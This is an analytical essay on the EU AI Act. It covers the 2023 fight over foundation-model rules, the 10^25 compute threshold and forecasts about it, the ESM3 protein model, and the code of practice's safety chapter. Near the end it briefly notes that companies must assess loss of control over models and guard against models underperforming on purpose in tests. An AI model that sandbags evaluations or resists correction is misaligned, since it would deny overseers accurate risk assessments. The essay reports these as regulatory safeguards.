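The letter to the German government said that "a weakened or failed AI Act" would be "a historic failure" if it did not cover foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The Future of Life Institute thought an Act with only voluntary codes might become a "paper tiger". It cited as a precedent the company X, which had left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation while the Commission could do nothing about it. The institute also noted that model cards dated from 2019 and that developers already used them widely, so making them compulsory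 would change little.

Bengio was less demanding than some of his co-signatories. He told Marcus by email that the criterion for separating the tiers was imperfect and would need refining, but that a compromise with some criterion was far better than leaving foundation models out. To meet that standard, the Act only had to contain some binding duties for the most capable models.

Jascha Bareis, writing in Verfassungsblog, a German forum for constitutional law, blamed lobbying by large technology companies and cited an estimate that the industry spent over €97 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. That figure explains little about November 2023, because it covers lobbying on all subjects. Most of the money also came from American companies, but the governments that changed position had European companies to protect, one of which employed a former French minister. Lobbying clearly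 mattered, but personal access to three governments probably mattered more than spending in Brussels.

Davies reported on a YouGov survey of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, commissioned by Control AI, a group campaigning for strict rules. More than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models, and over 80% wanted the developers to be legally liable for damage. The survey shows that voters in those countries were not demanding an exemption, though few of them can have had a settled view on foundation models.

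Almost all of these warnings were about what would follow if the governments got their way, and most came with no indication of how likely that was. Meyer came closer to an outright forecast when he wrote on 27 November that the chances of the negotiations slipping into 2024 were "pretty high", and that 2024 would be a bad year for careful lawmaking because of the elections. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) said that the three governments' reversal could jeopardise the entire Act.

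### The deal of December 2023

The Parliament never accepted the joint paper. Meyer quoted Voss, the German MEP whom Zenner advised, as saying, "We cannot accept [their] proposal on foundation models." Table.Media reported that by 21 November the Parliament had clearly rejected the paper, and that statutory rules for foundation models would foreseeably fail to win a qualified majority in the Council. Each side could now block the law but could not pass its own version.

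To break the deadlock, the Commission proposed a text that replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". It kept two tiers but lightened the duties. Makers of particularly powerful models would at least have to document them and accept official monitoring. A Parliament official told TIME that the Commission had proposed the two-tier approach as an "honest broker", because the Council was worried about the scope of the Parliament's text. The joint paper had rejected that approach. Meyer called the new text "weak sauce" by the Parliament's standards, but it gave both sides a basis for negotiation. Spain then adjusted its own compromise, and the governments' ambassadors met to discuss it on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported.

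The last trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models, according to IAPP. Under these terms, the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, and all providers would publish detailed summaries of their training content. Disagreement over foundation models had threatened to end the negotiations during the previous month, but a dispute over police use of AI prolonged the final talks. The negotiators announced a deal on the whole Act late on Friday 8 December.

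No public record shows why the three governments gave way. Timing must have helped, because a failure in December would have pushed the Act towards the June elections and a new Parliament. The Commission's text had also removed some of what the companies had complained about, since the lower tier's requirements were mainly about documentation and copyright. The three governments may also have accepted rules for models in return for concessions on other disputes. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the negotiations for the Parliament with Brando Benifei, had said in November that the disputes over models, facial recognition and enforcement were linked and that the negotiators would have to solve them together. Many governments cared a great deal about facial recognition for the police.

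Resistance continued after the deal. On 11 December Macron complained in a speech in Toulouse that Europe was regulating things it would soon no longer produce or invent. While officials turned the political agreement into a legal text in January, France and Germany, among others, withheld their support. Germany agreed to back the text at the end of the month. France kept its reservations longest, but a blocking minority never formed, and on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. The Parliament and the Council approved it that spring.

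### What the three governments won and lost

The joint paper is short enough to compare point by point with Articles 51 to 56 and the related fines and dates.

| Joint paper, November 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the application of AI, not the technology | A separate chapter of duties for providers of models, whatever the use | Lost |
| No two-tier approach | Two tiers, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Lost |
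| Distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems | Separate definitions of the two | Won |
| A compulsory model card covering capabilities, limits and tests | Technical documentation for the authorities, and information for companies that build on the model | Won, but the Act adds a copyright policy and a public training summary |
| Codes of conduct in place of untested rules | A code of practice as one way of meeting binding duties | Partly won |
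| A governance body that could write guidelines and check the cards | An AI Office that can demand information, evaluate models and propose fines | Won, with far more power than they asked for |
| No sanctions at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, with enforcement powers starting a year after the duties | Mostly lost |
| Sanctions only after repeated breaches and a new impact assessment | No such condition | Lost |
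| European standards as a tool for adapting to change | A European standard, once it exists, gives a presumption of compliance | Won |

The governments lost on the main question, whether the law would bind model makers at all, but did better on how it would do so. The Act leaves the hardest questions to the code of practice, which providers helped to write. Anyone who had feared that developers would draft their own rules would see that as a real concession. The Future of Life Institute's example of X and the disinformation code applies only in part, because a provider that rejects the code of practice must still meet its duties under the Act.

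The year between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement looks a little like the observation period in the joint paper, but it ended on a fixed date, and nobody had to prove repeated breaches first. It is also unclear whether the joint paper led to this delay, because EU laws of this kind usually phase in their duties.

Spain's proposal of October 2023 would have required approved outside experts to test the most capable models and outsiders to audit them after release, but the final articles do not require an independent tester. Bommasani and colleagues found the same gap when they compared the Act with their own centre's compromise proposal of December 2023, which had asked for access for independent auditors. They also found that the Parliament's text and the centre's proposal had both aimed most disclosures at the public. Of the 25 requirements they counted in the Act for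 general-purpose models, only the summary of training data must be made public. Fines, however, rose from 2% of turnover in the Parliament's text to 3% in the Act.

Critics of the most capable models lost ground in the dispute, mainly on independent checks and public information. It is reasonable to think the joint paper contributed to this, because it pulled the whole negotiation towards the governments' position. How much it contributed is hard to say, since the Council had been uneasy about the reach of the Parliament's text before November, and some of these points might have gone the same way in an ordinary trilogue.

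### How the forecasts did

RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posted the question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* on the forecasting site Metaculus on 10 October 2023, a month before the walkout. *EU Agrees on Landmark AI Regulation Deal*, Improve the News' digest of the December coverage, reported a Metaculus forecast of 95%. The question resolved as "yes" on 12 July 2024, the day the Act was published. The final forecast was 99%, and 92 people took part.

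These figures deserve less credit than they seem to. The 95% appeared with the news of the deal, when the negotiators had already agreed on rules for models and only the formal votes remained. It doesn't show that the forecasters stayed confident in mid-November, when Zenner gave the entire Act even odds.

The question, whether the Act will "implement regulations on foundation models", is also worded broadly. A compulsory model card with no penalties would literally meet that description, as would a short list of documentation duties. Someone could have expected the three governments to win and still have answered "yes" with some confidence, so the high number is compatible with expecting either strong rules or almost none. A better question for the crisis would have been whether the final Act would allow fines for providers of foundation models, or whether it would have a separate tier for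 the most capable models. The joint paper opposed both, at least at the outset, and the Act contains both.

Another Metaculus question, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021), opened in December 2021. Its 55 forecasters ended with a central estimate of 30 May 2024, nine days after the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. That last estimate came after the Parliament had voted in March, when only the Council's approval was left, so it is little evidence of how well anyone foresaw the date in 2022 or during the crisis.

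Meyer's forecast that the deal would slip into 2024 was wrong by about three weeks. Zenner's 50-50 estimate is harder to judge because one outcome cannot show that an even chance was wrong. The Act passed before the elections, and he said his estimate of 0 to 10% reflected his mood on a single afternoon.

The industry's strongest predictions held up no better. Cédric O had said that the Act could kill Mistral. In September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began, the company raised €1.7 billion from investors led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Neither Mistral's founders nor their investors behaved as if the Act had made building models in Europe hopeless. This doesn't settle whether the rules hurt European companies, since nobody can observe how Mistral would have done without them, and the Act it faced was milder than the Parliament's text that the June letter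 attacked.

The fear that the Act would end up with nothing binding on foundation models did not come true. The fear that pressure from the three governments would weaken the rules came partly true, since the rules lack outside tests and rely heavily on a code. Most of the letters could be read as predicting either outcome, which makes them hard to score. Bengio's warning is the easiest to score because he had said what he would settle for, and the Act met it.

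The letters may also have helped to prevent what they warned about, so a warning that did not come true was not necessarily a bad one. But the timing suggests that they did not have a large effect. The Parliament had rejected the joint paper by 21 November, and Meyer was already describing the Commission's compromise on 27 November, the day before the letter to the German government. The letters therefore reached the three governments after the main obstacle to the governments' plan was in place. They could still have made it more embarrassing for the German government in particular to hold out, and it did later accept the text. But the Parliament had more leverage, because it could refuse to pass the Act, and its negotiators had shown on 10 November that they were prepared to walk out of the talks.

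## 2023 to 2026: the computing threshold and forecasts that it would go out of date

The deal of December 2023 kept two tiers of duties. To decide which models belonged in the upper tier, the negotiators chose training compute, which Aleph Alpha had rejected as a measure of risk, and set the threshold at 10^25 operations. Critics soon predicted that the number would go out of date. Some expected computing to become so cheap that the upper tier would fill up with unremarkable models, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. Others expected developers to build dangerous models with too little compute to reach it, which would be a reason to lower it or use another measure.

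### How to count training compute

The simplest method is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each can do per second, the length of the training in seconds, and the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice. That share, called utilisation, is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

A developer running 10,000 chips at 35% utilisation, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would do 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second in total and pass the 10^25 threshold in about 33 days. At 50% utilisation it would need 23 days. A cluster ten times as large would need a little over three days at 35%. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, does 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the chip would take about a thousand years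 to reach the threshold.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, set out this method and a second one based on the model's size and the amount of training text. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text, such as part of a word). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. The calculation is harder for models with more complex designs, such as those that use only some of their parameters for each token.

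Developers also have to know which operations to count. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, includes all those meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the main run, when the model learns from a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows.

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted to count only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14%. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

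Their figures date from before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total under recital 111 is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model enters the upper tier. It would stay out if only pre-training counted. The recital's broader count looks like the better choice for a law that has to last, even if it was less convenient in 2024.

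### Why Europe chose 10^25 and the United States 10^26

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating. It told companies to notify the government when they were developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected it from theft, and to share the results of their safety tests. This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department issued a more detailed definition. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

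No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed his executive order, so the order's reporting rule was for the next generation of models. The first to reach that level in the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

The EU set its threshold just below the computation used to train the best models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and that Google used 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, while Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2. All three models were announced in 2023. The European Commission has described the threshold as an initial one, meant to single out the most advanced models. Training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were doing it.

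The threshold reflects the state of the art in 2023, and nobody derived it from a test of how dangerous a model trained with that much compute is. Heim and Koessler thought the risks were too uncertain for anyone to do so. The threshold becomes harder to defend over time because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, and the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

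### The forecast that the tier would fill up

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025) made the most precise version of the first forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They estimated that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. They projected both counts to the end of 2028, along with the number of models above a threshold that moves with the largest training run.

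| Which models count | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26, by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, each year from 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

Kumar and Manning started with the world's total compute for AI. Training compute in Epoch's database had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a more detailed analysis of chip production and data centres implied 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, which works out at about 4.1-fold a year. They admitted the weighting was subjective.

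Next they assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% into training models for release in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and running models for users. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they assumed that each year's largest model would use between 5% and 50% of it, and that the rest would follow the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models of one size received about ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth as large. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra used 90% of all training compute.

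The pattern explains why the number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster over time. If a group has ten times the compute of the group below and its models are ten times as large, the two groups contain about the same number of models. Suppose each group has 15 new models a year. When the largest run is at 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 covers one group, or 15 new models a year. When the largest run reaches 10^27, it covers two groups, or 30 new models a year, and each further tenfold increase adds another 15. A threshold that moves with the largest run always covers one group, so the bottom row of the table stays flat.

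Kumar and Manning did not claim that the Act would cover 165 models. Developers sell some models only in China, companies might keep others out of Europe to avoid the rules, and the Act might not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. The count could also be too low, because Epoch's database includes only notable models and so misses many smaller ones, and a company that heavily modifies someone else's model may become a provider too. The forecast assumes that the historical pattern continues, and it does not predict whether the Commission would change the threshold.

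The practical worry was that a regulator expecting 20 models and getting 165 would not have enough staff, and that many firms would carry duties meant for a few. Raising the threshold would only delay the problem. Epoch projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the Commission had raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, the count would have been back at its April 2025 level within two years.

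### The forecast that dangerous models would slip under

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, was the best-known proponent of the second forecast. She argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds based on it could soon become obsolete. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* named more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning as causes of obsolescence. It added that the code of practice might matter little if regulators sorted models into the wrong tier. A fourth cause is the compute used when people run the model. The Act's count of training compute deals with some of these causes better than others.

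Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, and the operation count does not correct for this. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as good as GPT-4 would need about 5 × 10^24 operations two years later, half the threshold. Heim and Koessler agreed that algorithms were improving in this way but expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

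In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives the small model abilities that would otherwise take far more training. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate those answers but does not mention the compute used to train the larger model, which is usually much greater. A company could therefore use 10^26 operations to train one model and a few per cent as many to produce a second that performs nearly as well, and the second might stay below the threshold.

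Reinforcement learning and other improvements after pre-training add a lot of capability for the compute they use. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26. The compute count includes only the operations these improvements use, so it misses most of the gain.

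The last cause is the compute that models use after release, which adds nothing to the training total. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers, and it does better the more compute it uses on each question. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch usually estimates it from benchmark scores, but it stopped doing so for models like o1 because their scores no longer have the usual relation to training compute.

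Heim and Koessler accepted most of these points but still defended the threshold as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look, a smaller role than its critics supposed. They argued that test results should then decide what precautions a model needs. A developer knows its training compute before training starts, while capability tests require a finished model and user numbers are available only after release. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the amount of compute used. Cheating is also hard, since a developer that cuts its compute will usually end up with a weaker model.

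This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the filter misses some models, because regulators are unlikely to test a model it missed unless they have another way to find it. Heim and Koessler also pointed out that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips and better evidence that models of a given size are safe are reasons to raise it.

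Hacker and colleagues, who criticise the Act's definition, also object to using compute as the measure, because a model that took enormous compute may hardly affect society if few people use it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they run on. Two studies for the Joint Research Centre offer alternatives to compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, and a study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines benchmarks into one score for general capability. Either would describe risk better than compute, but neither is available before training.

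### How the Act lets the Commission correct the line

The law's drafters expected some of this. The Commission can change the threshold for all models by delegated act and supplement it with benchmarks and indicators. The Act also allows individual models above or below the threshold to be reclassified.

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate models below the computing threshold. These include parameter count, training data size, types of input and output, benchmark results, and reach, which the Act presumes to be high when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which could matter for models behind AI agents. Alerts from the scientific panel can also prompt a designation. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported in August 2026 that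 the panel had 60 members, with Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser.

A provider that contests the classification of a model above the compute threshold bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects what the model can do. A provider has a better case if its model is just over the threshold and has weak test results than if its model is at ten times the threshold, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

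The Commission adopted those guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, according to DLA Piper. They include an annex on training compute (European Commission, 2025). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the duty to notify can begin before training ends because the recitals are based on the assumption that companies plan and reserve their compute in advance. The developer with 10,000 chips would pass the threshold on day 33. If it had booked them for 60 days, it would know from the start that the run would end at about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so the two weeks for notifying would begin when it settled the plan.

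The guidelines also say when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. In the Commission's earlier version, as Pinsent Masons describes it, a modification of an upper-tier model counted if it took more than a third of 10^25 operations, about 3.3 × 10^24. The final version sets the limit at a third of the compute used to train the original model, or a third of the threshold if the company cannot find out that figure. A company that modifies a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would therefore become its provider only if it used more than 2 × 10^25 of its own. Few companies that adapt models use nearly that much, which matters most for those that fine-tune open-weight models.

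Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's abilities using a small share of its original training compute, so a company could make a model noticeably more dangerous while staying far below the rule's one-third threshold. The rule uses compute to measure a modification because there is no agreed measure of how much a modification changes a model's abilities.

### A protein model that the rules do not reach

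Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) tested the second forecast on a real model in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, represents a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. It fills in whichever parts the user leaves out, so researchers can use it to design new proteins. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and anyone can download it. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions only through its online service, which has safety filters.

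Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective, and that their model of an attack combines obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access into a single step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. They argue that the danger is still plausible enough that Article 55 would require the company to assess it.

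They found two barriers to applying the Act. The compute threshold is the smaller one, because the Commission can designate a model below it, and Annex XIII names biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of data. The larger barrier is that only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act. The July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, in text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The guidelines list models of weather and physical systems as examples that don't qualify. ESM3 handles proteins and no human language, so it does not count as general-purpose, and the Commission cannot designate it.

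The barrier comes partly from the guidelines and partly from the Act. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data show "significant generality", and this would include ESM3. But the typical examples in Recital 99 are text, audio, image and video models. Since the guidelines do not bind the courts, the Commission could read the Act more broadly and designate ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues call this the easiest short-term remedy and want the Commission to revise the guidelines as well. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, or adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

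One of the paper's figures looks wrong. It lists 1.07 × 10^24 operations as the training compute of the smallest version, ten times the 10^23 in the guidelines. But six operations for each of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens make only about 6.5 × 10^21. The figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If it belongs there, the downloadable model probably falls below the guidelines' compute line as well as failing the language test, so dropping the language test would not be enough to bring it under the rules, and the gap is wider than the paper suggests. Even the largest version is at about a tenth of the 10^25 threshold, so no plausible change to that threshold would have helped.

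The 2023 US executive order addressed this problem with a lower threshold for biological models. A similar rule in the EU would probably need a change in the law, because the Act's upper tier covers only general-purpose models.

### How many models have passed the line

Epoch's public list has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. Epoch names another 22 that it believes are below that threshold but cannot rule out. The list's newest entries date from mid-2025, so it confirms the starting point of Kumar and Manning's forecast but provides little evidence about what followed.

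These counts are uncertain because most developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch rates only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision and 10 as speculative. When it tested its method of working back from benchmark scores on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. The AI Office can demand developers' own figures, but outsiders who want to know which models are in the upper tier must rely on estimates with errors of this size.

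Three of the 33 are video generators, which may not be general-purpose models, and Epoch counted Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it. The models come from 12 developers, of which only Mistral is European. That is still consistent with one of the November 2023 letters in favour of binding rules, which said that fewer than 20 companies worldwide would have to comply. A developer can also reuse much of its risk assessment for similar models. The burden on firms has therefore grown more slowly than the number of models suggests, though the AI Office still has to look at each model.

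### Whether the Commission used its powers

Governments began asking for a higher threshold before the duties applied. In January 2025, France wanted the Commission to update the number by 2 August, Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, Germany had joined France, and both wanted to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September and wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

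France had an obvious interest in a higher threshold. Epoch puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, so raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would have removed both from the upper tier, along with GPT-4. Raising it to 10^26 would have removed many more. Epoch gives a number for 25 of its 33 models, and only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are above 10^26. Somebody could reasonably agree that 10^25 was out of date and still hesitate to remove most of the models then in use from the upper tier.

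The threshold did not change in August 2025. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but planned to postpone new criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). On 9 April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months. The Omnibus of July 2026 left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. As far as the public record shows, the threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026.

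There is also no public sign of the Commission's promised list of models with systemic risk, or of any decision to designate a model. Article 52, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes the list. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, the Commission did not name the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers may well have notified the Commission of many models in private, but outsiders can't tell how many, or whether any provider has successfully argued that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

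In Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025), 85 forecasters gave a 35% chance of a designation by 31 December 2025. No designation is on record, so the forecast appears to have been mildly right. It deserves little weight, though, because the question was open for a single day, 18 to 19 November 2025, and counted forecasts from bots. Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting programs with short windows like this one, so many of the 85 may have been programs, though the number is unclear.

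The question was also a poor test of whether the upper tier was working, because a model above 10^25 enters that tier through the law's presumption and the provider's notification, without needing designation. The answer would still have been no if providers had notified the Commission of 30 models by December 2025.

### How the two forecasts stand

The forecast that many models would enter the tier has held up so far. Kumar and Manning's interval runs to the end of 2028, and the latest public count stops too early to show whether their figure of 165 is on course. But by 2026 the threshold had clearly fallen behind the definition it was meant to serve. Inflection-2, a 2023 model, sits right at the threshold at 1.0 × 10^25, yet it would not be counted among the most advanced models in 2026. France also read the trend correctly when it demanded an update by August 2025.

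Nobody has shown that this has done much harm. Kumar and Manning warned of overloaded regulators and overburdened firms, but there is little public evidence on either, partly because the Commission has not published its list. If the Commission raises the threshold before 2028, the tier will contain fewer models, but the projection will still be right about how many passed 10^25.

The best evidence for the other forecast comes from reasoning models, which, like o1, work through a problem before answering. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 operations because they are small, although they came out of the same programme as o1 and o3, which are probably above it. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which became one of the most talked-about models in the world, and reported scores close to o1's on several mathematics and coding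 tests. DeepSeek says it trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters in use for each one, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the threshold. The reinforcement learning that followed would have had to use about twice as much compute as the main run to bring the total to 10^25.

Hooker was therefore right that compute would stop tracking capability closely, and this happened within about a year of the Act's publication. That alone does not confirm the forecast that *dangerous* models would escape the threshold. No one has traced serious harm to a general-purpose model that the threshold missed, and the case against ESM3 rests on what it might make easier. Epoch estimates that the flagship models of the largest American developers up to mid-2025 all exceed the threshold, so it still covered most of the models it was written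 for. Epoch's list has no estimates for the leading models of 2026.

Heim and Koessler's defence of the threshold depended on regulators using compute as a first filter and other evidence to catch the models it missed. The Act lets the Commission do this for a model like R1, which plainly generates language and could be designated under Annex XIII if the Commission judged its capabilities equivalent. There is no public evidence that the Commission has tried to do so.

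## 2024 to 2025: the code of practice and the firms that would not sign it

Developers of models in the upper tier must meet Article 55, which leaves most of the detail to the code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code between October 2024 and July 2025. During that time, campaigners and several members of the European Parliament warned that AI companies would get the code weakened, while company lobbyists warned that major firms would refuse to sign it. The two forecasts were in tension, because a company has less reason to refuse a weak code.

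### Why a code, and who wrote it

The Act borrows its method from product safety law, in which legislators set general requirements and European standards bodies write the technical rules that manufacturers follow. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how heavily the Act relies on such standards. They take years to write, and Farrell and Emborg (2024), in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, expected none for general-purpose models before August 2027, two years after the duties began. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called the code a bridge to those standards.

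A code is also easier to revise than a law. According to the European Commission, the AI Office plans to review this one at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each new version. Signatories can therefore decline to sign a stricter version, which gives them some influence over each revision.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a legal scholar, chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher, chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, the group on company governance. Bengio had signed the November 2023 letters asking for binding duties. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect, and Rishi Bommasani,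 who had compared the drafts of the Act.

The AI Office opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On 23 October it held a separate workshop for model providers. More provider workshops followed, and campaigners objected that these gave companies better access to the chairs than anyone else had. The first draft appeared on 14 November, and participants had two weeks to comment. Two more drafts followed in December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The drafters meant to finish in May, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) noted, but the final text came out on 10 July, 23 days before providers' duties under the Act began.

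The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter offers any provider a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, signatories agree to collect only content they may lawfully access, respect reservations of rights by authors and publishers, reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works, and accept complaints. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs wrote that they had assumed while drafting that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

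### What the safety chapter asks of a company

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments, which cover a model from development to the years after its release.

A signatory starts by writing a framework, a standing document on how it will assess and limit the systemic risks of its models. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before release. A company that notifies on 1 September and wants to release on 1 October has until 17 September. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The framework must also include the company's forecast, with reasons, of when it will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now.

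The company then identifies the risks. It must always assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It must also look for other risks, using a longer list of examples that includes threats to privacy, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes.

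For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm might come about, and estimates its probability and severity. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, and they need a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also guard against the model underperforming on purpose. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. The requirements for the final estimate are much looser, and a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

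Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, include at least one level that the model has not reached, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again.

Each company sets these thresholds itself. Suppose one firm sets its first cyber level at a model that can break into a bank's network unaided, and another sets it at a model that can help an amateur write working malware. If both build a model that can help the amateur but can't break into the bank, only the second firm has to apply the safeguards it promised for that level, even though both have followed the procedure. The AI Office can still tell the first firm that its threshold is unjustified, so the strength of the chapter depends a great deal on how closely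 the office reads these documents.

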